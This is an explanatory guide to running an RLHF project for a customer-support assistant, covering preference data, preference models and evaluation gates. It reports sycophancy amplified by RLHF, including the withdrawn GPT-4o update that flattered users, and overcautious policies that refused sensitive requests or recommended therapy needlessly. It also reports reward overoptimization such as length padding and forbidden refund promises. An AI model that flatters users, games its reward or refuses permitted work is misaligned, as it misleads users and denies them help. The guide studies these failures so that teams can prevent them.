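# Running an RLHF Project for a Product: The Order of Data Collection, Preference Model Evaluation and Policy Evaluation

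## What an RLHF project builds, and why the order matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to specify. A test suite can show whether code works, but no comparable test can show whether a reply to an annoyed customer is tactful. So the team asks people to compare replies and trains on their choices. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and developers have since used some version of it to train most large commercial assistants.

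An RLHF project produces two models, a policy that users talk to and a preference model that scores answers. Users never see the preference model, but its scores shape most of how the policy responds to people. Much of the difficulty lies in the preference model, because the team has to rely on it to train the policy before anyone can see the results.

### The models and the data they learn from

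An RLHF project starts from a pretrained model. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* that a language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the preceding tokens (chunks of words), it predicts the next one, and repeating this produces a whole answer. In pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from enormous amounts of web text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it may follow a customer's complaint with a second complaint instead of a reply.

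Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The team gathers prompts with example answers and trains the model to imitate them, which teaches it the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. InstructGPT needed only about 10,000 examples for this, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The resulting model is the starting point for everything that follows.

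Imitation shows a model what acceptable answers look like, but not which of two acceptable answers is better. Preference pairs provide that information. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a person preferred. The team uses many such pairs to train a preference model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Many papers call this a "reward model".

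The last term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is any rule that turns a situation into an action. Here the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the language model being trained to serve users. When training begins, it is a copy of the starting model.

### One prompt, two answers

A hypothetical company sells kitchen appliances online and wants a customer-support assistant. Its rules allow returns for any reason within 30 days and a free replacement for a faulty item within two years. A customer writes 40 days after delivery to say that her kettle leaks and she wants her money back.

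The starting model picks its words partly at random, so the team can get two different answers from it. Answer A explains that the return period has ended, offers a free replacement and asks for the order number. Answer B apologises warmly and promises a full refund by Friday, which the company's rules forbid. A rater who can see the rules picks A, and the two answers together with that choice make one preference pair.

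Once the team has several thousand pairs, it trains the preference model, adjusting it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. Suppose the model now gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Only the gap between the scores is meaningful. Under the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), so a gap of one point gives 73%.

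The next step, training the policy, doesn't involve the raters. The policy receives a prompt and writes a new answer, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT's run used 31,000 prompts. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, limits that movement. In the basic recipe nobody reads the answers during the run, so nobody catches the preference model's mistakes as they happen.

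### Three documented projects

Companies seldom publish this work in detail, and three exceptions supply most of the industrial evidence.

The oldest is Anthropic's research assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes it from the rating interface to the finished policy. Its models are now outdated, but few later accounts show as clearly how a choice at one stage caused a problem at another.

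OpenAI has explained how it trains and reviews ChatGPT updates, mostly after something went wrong. Its main account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about an update it withdrew within days.

Meta's project developed the social chat models behind user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) reports on 15 versions built during 2024 and 2025, including one that failed.

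### What each stage takes from the one before

Raters can compare only the answers they are shown. If the starting model never offers the customer a replacement, no pair of answers can show that offering one is better than refusing. The preference model is therefore trained only on the kinds of answer that raters saw. The policy's only reward comes from the preference model's scores, so it can't learn anything about customers that those scores leave out.

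The policy changes during training while the preference model stays fixed. By the end of a successful run, the policy writes answers unlike the ones raters compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the scores predict preferences on the original data and on the trained policy's answers. In the book's example, if raters tended to choose longer answers, the preference model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The policy then pads its answers, which raises their scores but makes them less helpful. This is an example of overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

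The remedy is on-policy data, meaning pairs of answers from the current policy or a closely related model. In Anthropic's project, almost all the comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, and training was less stable when the policy was much smaller. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because small models' answers differed from those the preference models were trained on. Even so, policies more than fifty times smaller still improved.

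### How an early error grows

If the appliance company forgets to give its raters the returns policy, some of them will prefer the warm refund promise. How much this matters depends on whether their mistakes have a common cause. A rater who clicks the wrong button adds noise, which tends to average out over thousands of labels. But if everyone finds the promise appealing, collecting more labels will only reinforce the preference model's error.

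*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws this distinction for raters under sustained stress. That stress shifts preference labels in this way is still a hypothesis, but the statistical point holds for any cause that raters share. Even noise does more harm than the averaging argument suggests. It is concentrated on ambiguous prompts, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that preference models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns, which policy training then amplifies.

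Why amplify, rather than merely copy? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and the same algebra covers the refund promise. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and then rescales, where β stands for how hard the team optimizes. If a share *p* of the starting model's answers contain the forbidden promise, and the promise adds *d* points to the score, then after training the share is

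$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta d}}{p\,e^{\beta d} + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the starting model promises refunds in 20% of its answers to such prompts, and raters choose the answer with the promise in 62% of the comparisons where only one answer contains it. This mild preference is worth about half a point of score. The trained policy then makes the promise in 40% of its answers when β is 2, 65% when β is 4, and 83% when β is 6.

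The preference model in this example reproduced the raters' 62% exactly, yet training still turned a slight preference into the usual answer. Under the formula, the result stays at zero if *p* is zero, because optimization in this idealised setting amplifies a habit and cannot create one. Real training only approximates the formula, but in experiments across several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common, and that such gaps shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

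Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran into a less obvious version of this problem. To find the model's weaknesses, they had crowdworkers provoke it into harmful replies and choose the more harmful of each pair, which then became part of the conversation. This suited exploring bad behaviour, but after the first turn the data contained almost no information about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request, and flat refusals scored very well. Many of the resulting policies overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers eased the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. Fixing it properly required giving crowdworkers different instructions and collecting new data, which they left for future work.

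This is also why errors found late usually take more work to fix. If the appliance company notices the missing returns policy after 200 pairs, it rewrites the instructions and relabels those pairs. After the preference model exists, it must relabel far more pairs and retrain that model. After policy training, it must also repeat the training and every evaluation of the resulting policy, and after release, customers will already have been promised refunds. This only lists the work to redo, without measuring it, and some late errors will be easy to fix. Meta's models often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the preference model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. The team found the failures in live traffic, and fixing them took new fine-tuning data and extra preference pairs. The failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

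Projects also repeat the whole sequence, with each released model helping to produce data for the next, so an error in one model can carry into later ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and model-written answers containing it ended up among the SFT examples for later models. OpenAI first measured the rise after launching GPT-5.1. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the company had to rely on an instruction in its coding tool telling the model not to mention goblins.

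### Three questions, and the gates that answer them

An RLHF team needs to know whether the data is good, whether the preference model predicts which responses people prefer, and whether the policy is better for users. Partway through a project, the team will have plenty of encouraging numbers and can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The quality of the data depends on whether the labels reflect what the product needs, and a preference model's accuracy doesn't measure that. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A preference model that learned to favor such answers would predict the crowdworkers' choices correctly, but a product trained with it would give users dead links. This could happen even if the preference model were well calibrated, meaning that when it gives an answer a 70% chance of winning,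 people choose that answer about 70% of the time.

Predicting people's choices on the collected pairs also doesn't establish that the policy has improved. On prompts from user traffic, a preference model scored the answer from Meta's twelfth version higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons (its win rate). Meta then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new model and compares what they do. The share of people engaging rose by only 0.05%, and the amount of engagement among those people fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, saying that training had pushed the policy into answers on which the preference model was unreliable. The version failed by Meta's own measure, though whether more engagement means a better product for users is a separate question.

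Each question therefore needs its own check, made while a bad answer can still stop the work. A gate is a check that a stage must pass before the team starts the next one. The team agrees beforehand which result counts as failure and that failure means stopping, which an ordinary measurement doesn't require. Meta had such a rule for safety and deployed only models that passed both automated evaluation and a review by red-teamers, people who attack a model to expose harmful behaviour.

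In April 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy. That month the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's process didn't treat such remarks as grounds for blocking a release, and the company launched the update.

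The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout, and finished it in about 24 hours. It then committed to treating behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. In 2026, OpenAI added a check even earlier in the process for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff could use it.

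## Setting the target and choosing the starting model

Before the appliance company buys its first label, it needs a written description of the behaviour it wants and a set of prompts that resemble its customers' messages. It also needs a second set of prompts kept out of all training, and a score for the best it can do by prompting an existing model. These cost little compared with labelling, and without them the company would have nothing to compare its results against at the later gates. The company must also choose a starting model, which is hard to change later because the comparisons it buys will be between that model's answers.

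### A written target

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, is a useful example, though it covers far more than one product needs. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), most of its guidance consists of hard rules and defaults. No user or developer can override a hard rule, such as the refusal to help build a bomb. A default is the model's best guess at what people want when they haven't specified it. Hints in the conversation can override defaults on tone, but only an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness. The spec clarifies the boundaries with short examples, usually a compliant answer next to a violating one. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant answer provides it, while one that first demands an ethical justification is a violation.

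The appliance company's version might fill three pages. It could include a hard rule, such as "Never promise a refund that the returns policy forbids", and a default, such as "Keep replies short", which a customer can change by asking for more detail. The two answers about the leaking kettle make a good first example.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: serving what people really intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI made the change because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models increasingly meet situations that their instructions don't address and need to judge what people intend. The company also retired most of its detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports,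 and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer.

A product team probably shouldn't take this as permission to write less, because its raters have to choose between two particular answers. A rater who knows only that the company values "care" could pick either reply to the kettle customer. OpenAI sets a stricter standard for the rules in the Spec. One reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking them. A team can test its own text by having two colleagues mark the same 50 answers separately and revising the text wherever they disagree. In Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues instead let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. That suited a study of training methods, but a shop can't leave its returns policy to raters' intuition.

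Examples help only if they cover hard cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. For the appliance company, a refund request on day five is too easy to be useful. A better example is a customer who asked on day 28 and got no reply until day 35. Someone at the company has to decide whether she gets her money back, and it is much easier to do that now than after 5,000 raters' choices have settled it by accident.

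The target should also be within reach. OpenAI usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. If a target is much further off than that, raters may never see an answer that meets it. The people who write the target may also misjudge what users want, so they should ask some users. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed parts of it where they disagreed.

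### Prompts for training and prompts to lock away

The best source of prompts is real traffic, with personal details removed. Customers misspell product names, paste in half an order confirmation and ask three things at once, whereas employees who invent prompts tend to write tidier ones. Raw logs need some balancing, though. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of fully open models, describes drawing many prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Removing or reducing irrelevant topics, such as image requests and bare greetings, improved the model's behaviour in the team's informal tests. For preference training, the team capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts.

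A company without much traffic can have a model write more prompts. Bai and colleagues showed a large model about ten good human queries at a time and had it continue the list, which gave them 369,000 prompts to add to 137,000 from their comparison data. RLHF training was about as efficient with the generated prompts as with the originals. However, they were building a general assistant, and a model with no data from a company's customers may miss what those customers complain about.

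The team should set aside the evaluation prompts before any training, and should split the data by customer rather than by message so that parts of one conversation don't end up in both the training and test sets. Near-copies of test items can also end up in the training data. To catch these, the Olmo team compared runs of eight tokens and removed any training example that matched at least half of those runs in a test item. It ignored common phrases unrelated to the task, which in a support setting would include "thank you for contacting us".

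One locked set isn't quite enough, because a team that uses the same prompts to pick the best of 20 versions gradually fits its choices to those prompts. For long documents, the Olmo team used one benchmark during development and held another back as an unseen test. A support team can split its evaluation prompts the same way. Evaluation also takes compute, and the Olmo team used between 10% and 20% of its compute for evaluation while developing the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

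### The baseline

The project has to beat the best existing model with a good prompt, which is often better than people expect. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers turned a pretrained model into a usable assistant with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, before any evaluations existed. People who chatted with the models significantly preferred the prompted ones. The prompt contained no example of refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

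Prompting can beat RLHF on a narrow skill. When Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to a model already trained on Python code, its score on a programming test rose modestly. With a couple of examples in its prompt, the same code model without RLHF scored slightly higher than the RLHF version.

The appliance company should put real effort into the baseline, because a weak one makes any later model look like a success. It should put the returns policy and a few examples of good replies in the prompt, try several models, and record each model's cost, speed, and the share of evaluation prompts it answers well. If one of them already meets the target at an acceptable price, the company can stop there.

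### What pretraining has already settled

Preference training mostly changes which answer a model gives out of those it could already give. It teaches the model few new facts, because the model learns most of its facts in pretraining. The Olmo team put extra science, mathematics and code into pretraining, and its new base models improved on those subjects but got slightly worse on general knowledge than the previous generation. A team that starts from one of these models gets both the gains and the loss. Facts that change, such as prices and return periods, belong in the prompt, either written in directly or retrieved by a document search.

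Before committing to a model, the company should do the same check for languages by having a fluent speaker read a sample of answers in each language the product supports. If the pretraining text contained little Hungarian, for example, the raters will be choosing between two clumsy Hungarian replies, and neither choice will teach the model to write well.

A model's size affects both its quality and the cost of training and running it. In the usual 16-bit format, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model need about 14 gigabytes of memory, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model about 140. For conventional designs, the computation per token grows in roughly the same proportion. RLHF adds to the computation during training because the policy has to generate large numbers of answers. The company should work out what it can afford to serve at its busiest hour and choose the strongest model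 within that budget.

A starting model's licence needs checking before its quality, because some licences restrict commercial use and some providers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. If a lawyer finds such a restriction after labelling, the company may have to switch models and then collect much of its preference data again, because the old pairs show how a different model tends to answer.

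### Fine-tuning and context distillation

SFT gets the model to the point where its answers are worth comparing. The amount of data used varies widely. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe from the institute behind *Olmo 3*, used about a million, most of them written by other models, according to Lambert. *Olmo 3* lists more than two million for its standard chat model. These projects built general assistants from base models. A product team that starts from an already fine-tuned model needs SFT only for what its product adds, which is a far smaller job.

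SFT can also make a model worse at some tasks. In one Olmo experiment, adding examples of precise instruction-following to a basic mix raised the score on an instruction test from 61.7 to 74.1, while the score on a coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.6. The average over eight tests still rose, so a team should look at each test's score separately.

Anthropic's 2022 project skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had been given a long prompt. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text teaches the model something different. For example, if the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model given the list predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on it learns only that such lists are common and doesn't start out predicting 64.

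Context distillation keeps the first behaviour. The team takes a large body of ordinary text *X* and runs the original model on it with the prompt *C* in front, recording the probabilities it assigns to each next token. It then trains a copy to assign the same probabilities without the prompt, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here *p*₀ is the original model, *p*θ is the copy, and the KL divergence is zero when the two agree. The copy no longer needs the prompt, which saves computation on every reply and leaves more room for the customer's conversation. The copy did about as well as the prompted model on many of the evaluations in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, though people who talked to it seemed to notice a small decline. Bai and colleagues collected their first 86,000 comparisons with the distilled 52-billion-parameter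 model and started RLHF from it.

This approach appeals to small teams because 14 good conversations are easier to write than 10,000. But a model that imitates a helpful employee may imply it can do things it can't. The Anthropic researchers worried about a model implying that it could book a flight, and a support model could likewise imply that it can issue refunds.

### Does the training cost capability?

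Bai and colleagues ran RLHF on models of seven sizes and tested them on general benchmarks before and after. The small models performed considerably worse after training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and held steady when it did, except on trivia questions. Coding followed the same pattern. The researchers cautioned that their data, nearly all of it from the largest models, may have suited those models better.

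This result shouldn't be treated as a rule that models under 13 billion parameters are too small, because small models in 2022 were trained on much less data. Anthropic's models had trained on 400 billion tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model trained on about 6 trillion, fifteen times as many.

More recent evidence suggests that losses still happen, but in particular skills. *Olmo 3* gives scores for its 7-billion-parameter chat model after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate preference model, and after a final round of reinforcement learning:

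| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The fall in factual recall is far too big to be noise, since scores on that test typically varied by only about 0.16 points between runs. The larger 32-billion-parameter reasoning model also dropped, from 37.0 to 31.9 in the same stage, and to 30.9 when the team trained it for longer.

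The Olmo team's reinforcement learning differed from the 2022 experiment. It relied on automatic checks for mathematics, code and instruction following, and on a general-purpose language model to grade chat. It also dropped the usual KL penalty, and keeping it might have limited the decline. The habit of testing every skill the product depends on after each stage still applies to an RLHF project, because an average score would have hidden this decline behind the gains in mathematics.

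### The gate: a good answer at least sometimes

RLHF makes good answers more frequent, so the starting model must already answer most target prompts well at least some of the time. To check this, the team samples several answers to each development prompt and grades them against the written target.

If a share *p* of the model's answers to a prompt are good, and the samples are independent, the chance that *n* samples contain at least one good answer is

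$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 10% and 16 samples, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With *p* at 1%, the chance falls to 15%. Sixteen is a realistic number of samples, and the one Bai and colleagues most often used when picking the best of several answers.

When good answers are rare, the company also has to pay for more labels. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are good, the chance that exactly one of two random answers is good is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 10% and about 2% when *p* is 1%. In the second case, about 98 of every 100 comparisons the company pays for provide no information about the difference it cares about.

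The team has to count good answers separately for each prompt, because an overall rate of 10% could mean that every prompt gets a good answer one time in ten, or that a tenth of the prompts always get one and the rest never do. Sixteen samples per prompt would find at least one good answer for 81% of prompts in the first case and 10% in the second. A reasonable gate for the appliance company might be at least one good answer in 16 for 80% of its prompts. If a prompt gets no good answer in 16 tries, the model may still be able to answer it, since this happens about 19% of the time for a prompt with a true rate of 10%.

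Prompts that the model always answers well are of limited use too, since raters are choosing between two good replies. For one set of chat prompts, the Olmo team sampled eight answers to each prompt, measured their overlap with a reference answer, and removed prompts whose average overlap was below 0.1 or above 0.8.

When the model fails the gate, the company can usually choose a remedy by looking at how it failed. If the model doesn't know the warranty terms, the company can add them to the prompt. If it knows the terms but never offers a replacement, a few hundred SFT examples may be enough. If it can't follow a long complaint, the company needs a stronger model or should leave those complaints to its staff.

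### The cheaper routes

Full RLHF is the most laborious way to change a model's behaviour, and the company should know why the alternatives won't do.

Prompting is enough when the model behaves well once it's given the rules. Changing a prompt takes an afternoon, and the model doesn't need retraining when the returns policy changes. Anthropic researchers found in 2021 that prompting can work better than fine-tuning when there is very little data. They also found that a long prompt reduced the abilities of small models, probably by confusing them, so prompting is riskier for a company that must serve a very small model.

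SFT alone is enough when the team can write the answer it wants, as with a fixed format or a standard refund explanation. It stops helping when the examples are no better than what the model already produces. The Olmo team found that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, another open model, made its reasoning model worse. The same answers became useful when the team paired each with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, and trained its model to prefer the better answer.

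Those pairs needed no human labels, because the team assumed that the larger model's answer was better. For its chat model, the team also had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a range of models. The first attempt didn't help, probably because most of the answers were good and the pairs contained little contrast. The team fixed this by always including weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one. Both methods favoured long answers, so the team limited the length difference within each chat pair to 100 tokens.

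AI-generated pairs are therefore a cheap way to improve general helpfulness, but they can also pass on unintended habits. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 models factual questions, then told them that their correct answers were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter chat model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The DPO pairs contained no examples of giving in, but they marked a larger Qwen model's answers as preferred over a smaller one's. The larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and training on the pairs passed this tendency on. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

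Reading the pairs would not have caught this, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious ones barely helped. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 did less than half as much harm, perhaps because their answers came from many models. Blank and colleagues could largely predict the result from how often the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers gave in. A team can therefore test for this problem before it generates any data. If the model writing the appliance company's preferred answers tends to give in to angry customers, pairs about dishwasher settings might train the policy to do the same.

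An existing preference model saves even more work. The company can use it straight away to choose among several answers, or to provide the score in policy training. The model may score clear and polite replies highly, but it was not trained on this returns policy and could easily give the forbidden refund a higher score. The company can check for this with a couple of hundred pairs labelled by its own staff. If the model fails, it may still be a good starting point for training a new one, just as pretraining on public preference data reduces the number of labels needed.

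DPO changes the training method and leaves the source of the labels open, so it works with human or AI-made pairs. It treats the policy itself as the preference model. The score of an answer *y* is

$$\text{score}(y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability, and λ is a constant that the team sets. These scores go into the same Bradley-Terry formula as before, and training adjusts the policy until it predicts the raters' choices. With λ at 0.1, a one-point gap between answers A and B means that the odds of A over B have risen about 22,000-fold. That sounds drastic, but in a 100-token answer it takes only a 10.5% rise in the probability of each token.

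The team doesn't have to train a preference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. But the policy learns only from a fixed set of pairs, so if it picks up a new bad habit halfway through, nothing in the data penalises it. The team also ends up without a separate model for scoring new answers. More pairs don't always help, and the Olmo team had to tune the size of the dataset.

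Lambert thinks reinforcement learning is worth the extra work for leading models. He writes that DPO is far simpler but that methods using reinforcement learning "continue to win out", though he admits the benefit is hard to quantify. Recent open recipes mostly combine methods. Several from 2026 train specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one model. The Olmo 3 scores are more favourable to DPO for conversation, since DPO roughly doubled the chat score and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly, while adding a lot in mathematics. But a language model judged that chat test, and the reinforcement learning stage used no preference model trained on people's choices, so neither Lambert's account nor the Olmo 3 scores settle how DPO compares with RLHF on the same human data.

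For the appliance company, DPO on a few thousand human preference pairs is a sensible first attempt once prompting and SFT have fallen short. If the company later moves to RLHF, it can use the same pairs to train a preference model. The move makes sense if the policy keeps making new kinds of mistakes that the fixed pairs don't cover, and if the company expects to collect new comparisons and retrain regularly.

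## Collecting preference data and checking it early

Whether the appliance company chooses DPO or full RLHF, it needs several thousand preference pairs from people who know its rules. Labels are expensive, and bad ones look like good ones in the finished data. So the company should try its collection method on a small batch and check the result before committing most of the budget.

### Which prompts to label

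The company draws these prompts from its training pool, not its evaluation sets. A random sample would match what customers ask, but it could put too many labels on one topic. If a batch of leaking kettles causes a third of one month's messages, a third of the labels will be about kettles.

Caps prevent this. For InstructGPT, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one user, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For Meta's character chats, Nie and colleagues first filtered out private and unsafe material, then grouped the remaining prompts by meaning and thinned out near-duplicates. At least 10% of the final sample had to be first turns, because the opening reply shapes a user's impression of the character. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. The team also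 balanced the sample by language, region, conversation length, difficulty and what the user was trying to do.

The appliance company could apply the same rules to products instead of characters. But a capped sample doesn't show how common each complaint is, so the company also needs an uncapped sample to estimate how often its assistant will fail once deployed.

A new product may have no suitable traffic. People rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI had its labellers write the first prompts, some based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. InstructGPT's preference data eventually contained about 6,600 prompts from labellers and 26,600 from customers. The appliance company's support staff could write prompts based on old tickets until real conversations are available.

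### Which models write the answers

The two answers can come from one model sampled twice or from two versions of it. For its open Llama 2 chat models, Meta used two variants and also varied the temperature, which controls how random the wording is (*Llama 2*, 2023).

Answers that differ more are easier to judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, reports that the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one. But if one answer always comes from a much weaker model, the preference model may learn little beyond how to recognize that model's style.

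The answers should mostly be on-policy, which Lambert's *Preference Data* defines as coming from the current family of models. Meta's character project shows how quickly a preference model becomes less accurate on newer answers. The November 2024 preference model predicted 61.9% of raters' choices on saved conversations in the December batch, and only 54.6% in live chats. After the team added the December data to the training set, the next preference model predicted 74.2% and 66.9%. The batches may have differed in other ways too, so these results don't isolate the effect of the answers' source.

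In a more controlled experiment at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the project's first model, while the other was an even mixture that included answers from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

Recent studies of DPO give mixed results on whether a model learns more from its own answers or from another model's. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model improved by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, when trained on another model's answers, but had improved much more with its own. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a lightly trained Mistral model learned more from the answers of a far stronger Qwen model than from its own, while instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models did worse with outside answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the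 Best Choice* (2025) also found that the better source depends on how far training has progressed. One of its models, Zephyr, did better with its own answers once it had trained on outside ones. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy pairs helped mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference to open-ended writing.

Outside answers probably help a company less if it starts from a well-tuned chat model. RLHF is another reason to use its own model's answers, because the preference model will have to score the policy's new answers. Outside pairs can still supplement the company's own. Meta used public datasets while waiting for its first Llama 2 labels, and kept them in the mixture afterwards because it saw no harm from them.

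RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, so Bai and colleagues had several versions of the policy answering at once. The current model may also be too weak in some languages to produce answers worth comparing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a separate version of the model on 90% multilingual text and used it to collect non-English labels until pretraining had finished.

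Meta's character team also discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in length or in the number of emojis, so that the preference model wouldn't learn to score answers higher for those features. Emoji use still spiked in versions 11 and 12, and the team had to change its guidelines and data mixture. But a very strict filter would remove the pairs that show when a reply is too long.

### The screen and the scale

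The labelling screen should show raters everything they need to judge the replies. In the leaking kettle example, that means the customer's message, the delivery date, the returns policy and the two answers. The software should put the answers in random order and hide which model wrote each. Lambert calls interface design more art than science, because nobody has studied closely how small changes affect people's choices. Reply speed can also matter, because users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

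OpenAI's summarization team had labellers write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would have missed. Before looking at the returns policy, a support rater could similarly write down what the customer will expect after reading an answer. A rater who has written "She'll expect her money by Friday" will find it hard to overlook the problem with answer B.

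Raters can also rank more than two answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine at a time, and since *K* answers contain *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, one ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. This saves reading time, but 36 comparisons on one prompt are far less informative than 36 on different prompts.

Most projects ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. Llama 2's raters picked one of four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's preference model for helpfulness predicted their choice more often when they reported a larger difference. It was correct for 80.7% of the pairs at the top level, 67.5% and 60.9% at the next two, and 54.7% at the bottom.

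Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, but OpenAI found in 2020 that low-confidence labels, though less useful than confident ones, were still better to include than to omit. Recording the strength of each preference takes the rater a second or so and lets the company test both keeping and discarding the weak ones. A tie option is also reasonable if "both good" and "both bad" are separate buttons, because the team can use pairs of bad answers to see where the model needs work.

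Raters should record some facts about a reply separately from their preference. InstructGPT's labellers ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts and failure to follow the instruction. Meta's raters always recorded whether a reply was a needless refusal or a stock phrase. The appliance company should add a box for "promises something the rules forbid", so that it can count promises of forbidden refunds instead of inferring them from the preferences.

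### Writing instructions that raters can use

The written target describes how the assistant should behave, but raters also need to know how to choose between two answers that each meet only part of it. InstructGPT's final evaluation instructions are a good example. For most tasks, they rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Labellers can still prefer an answer that is slightly less truthful or more harmful if it is much more helpful and the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, labellers choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

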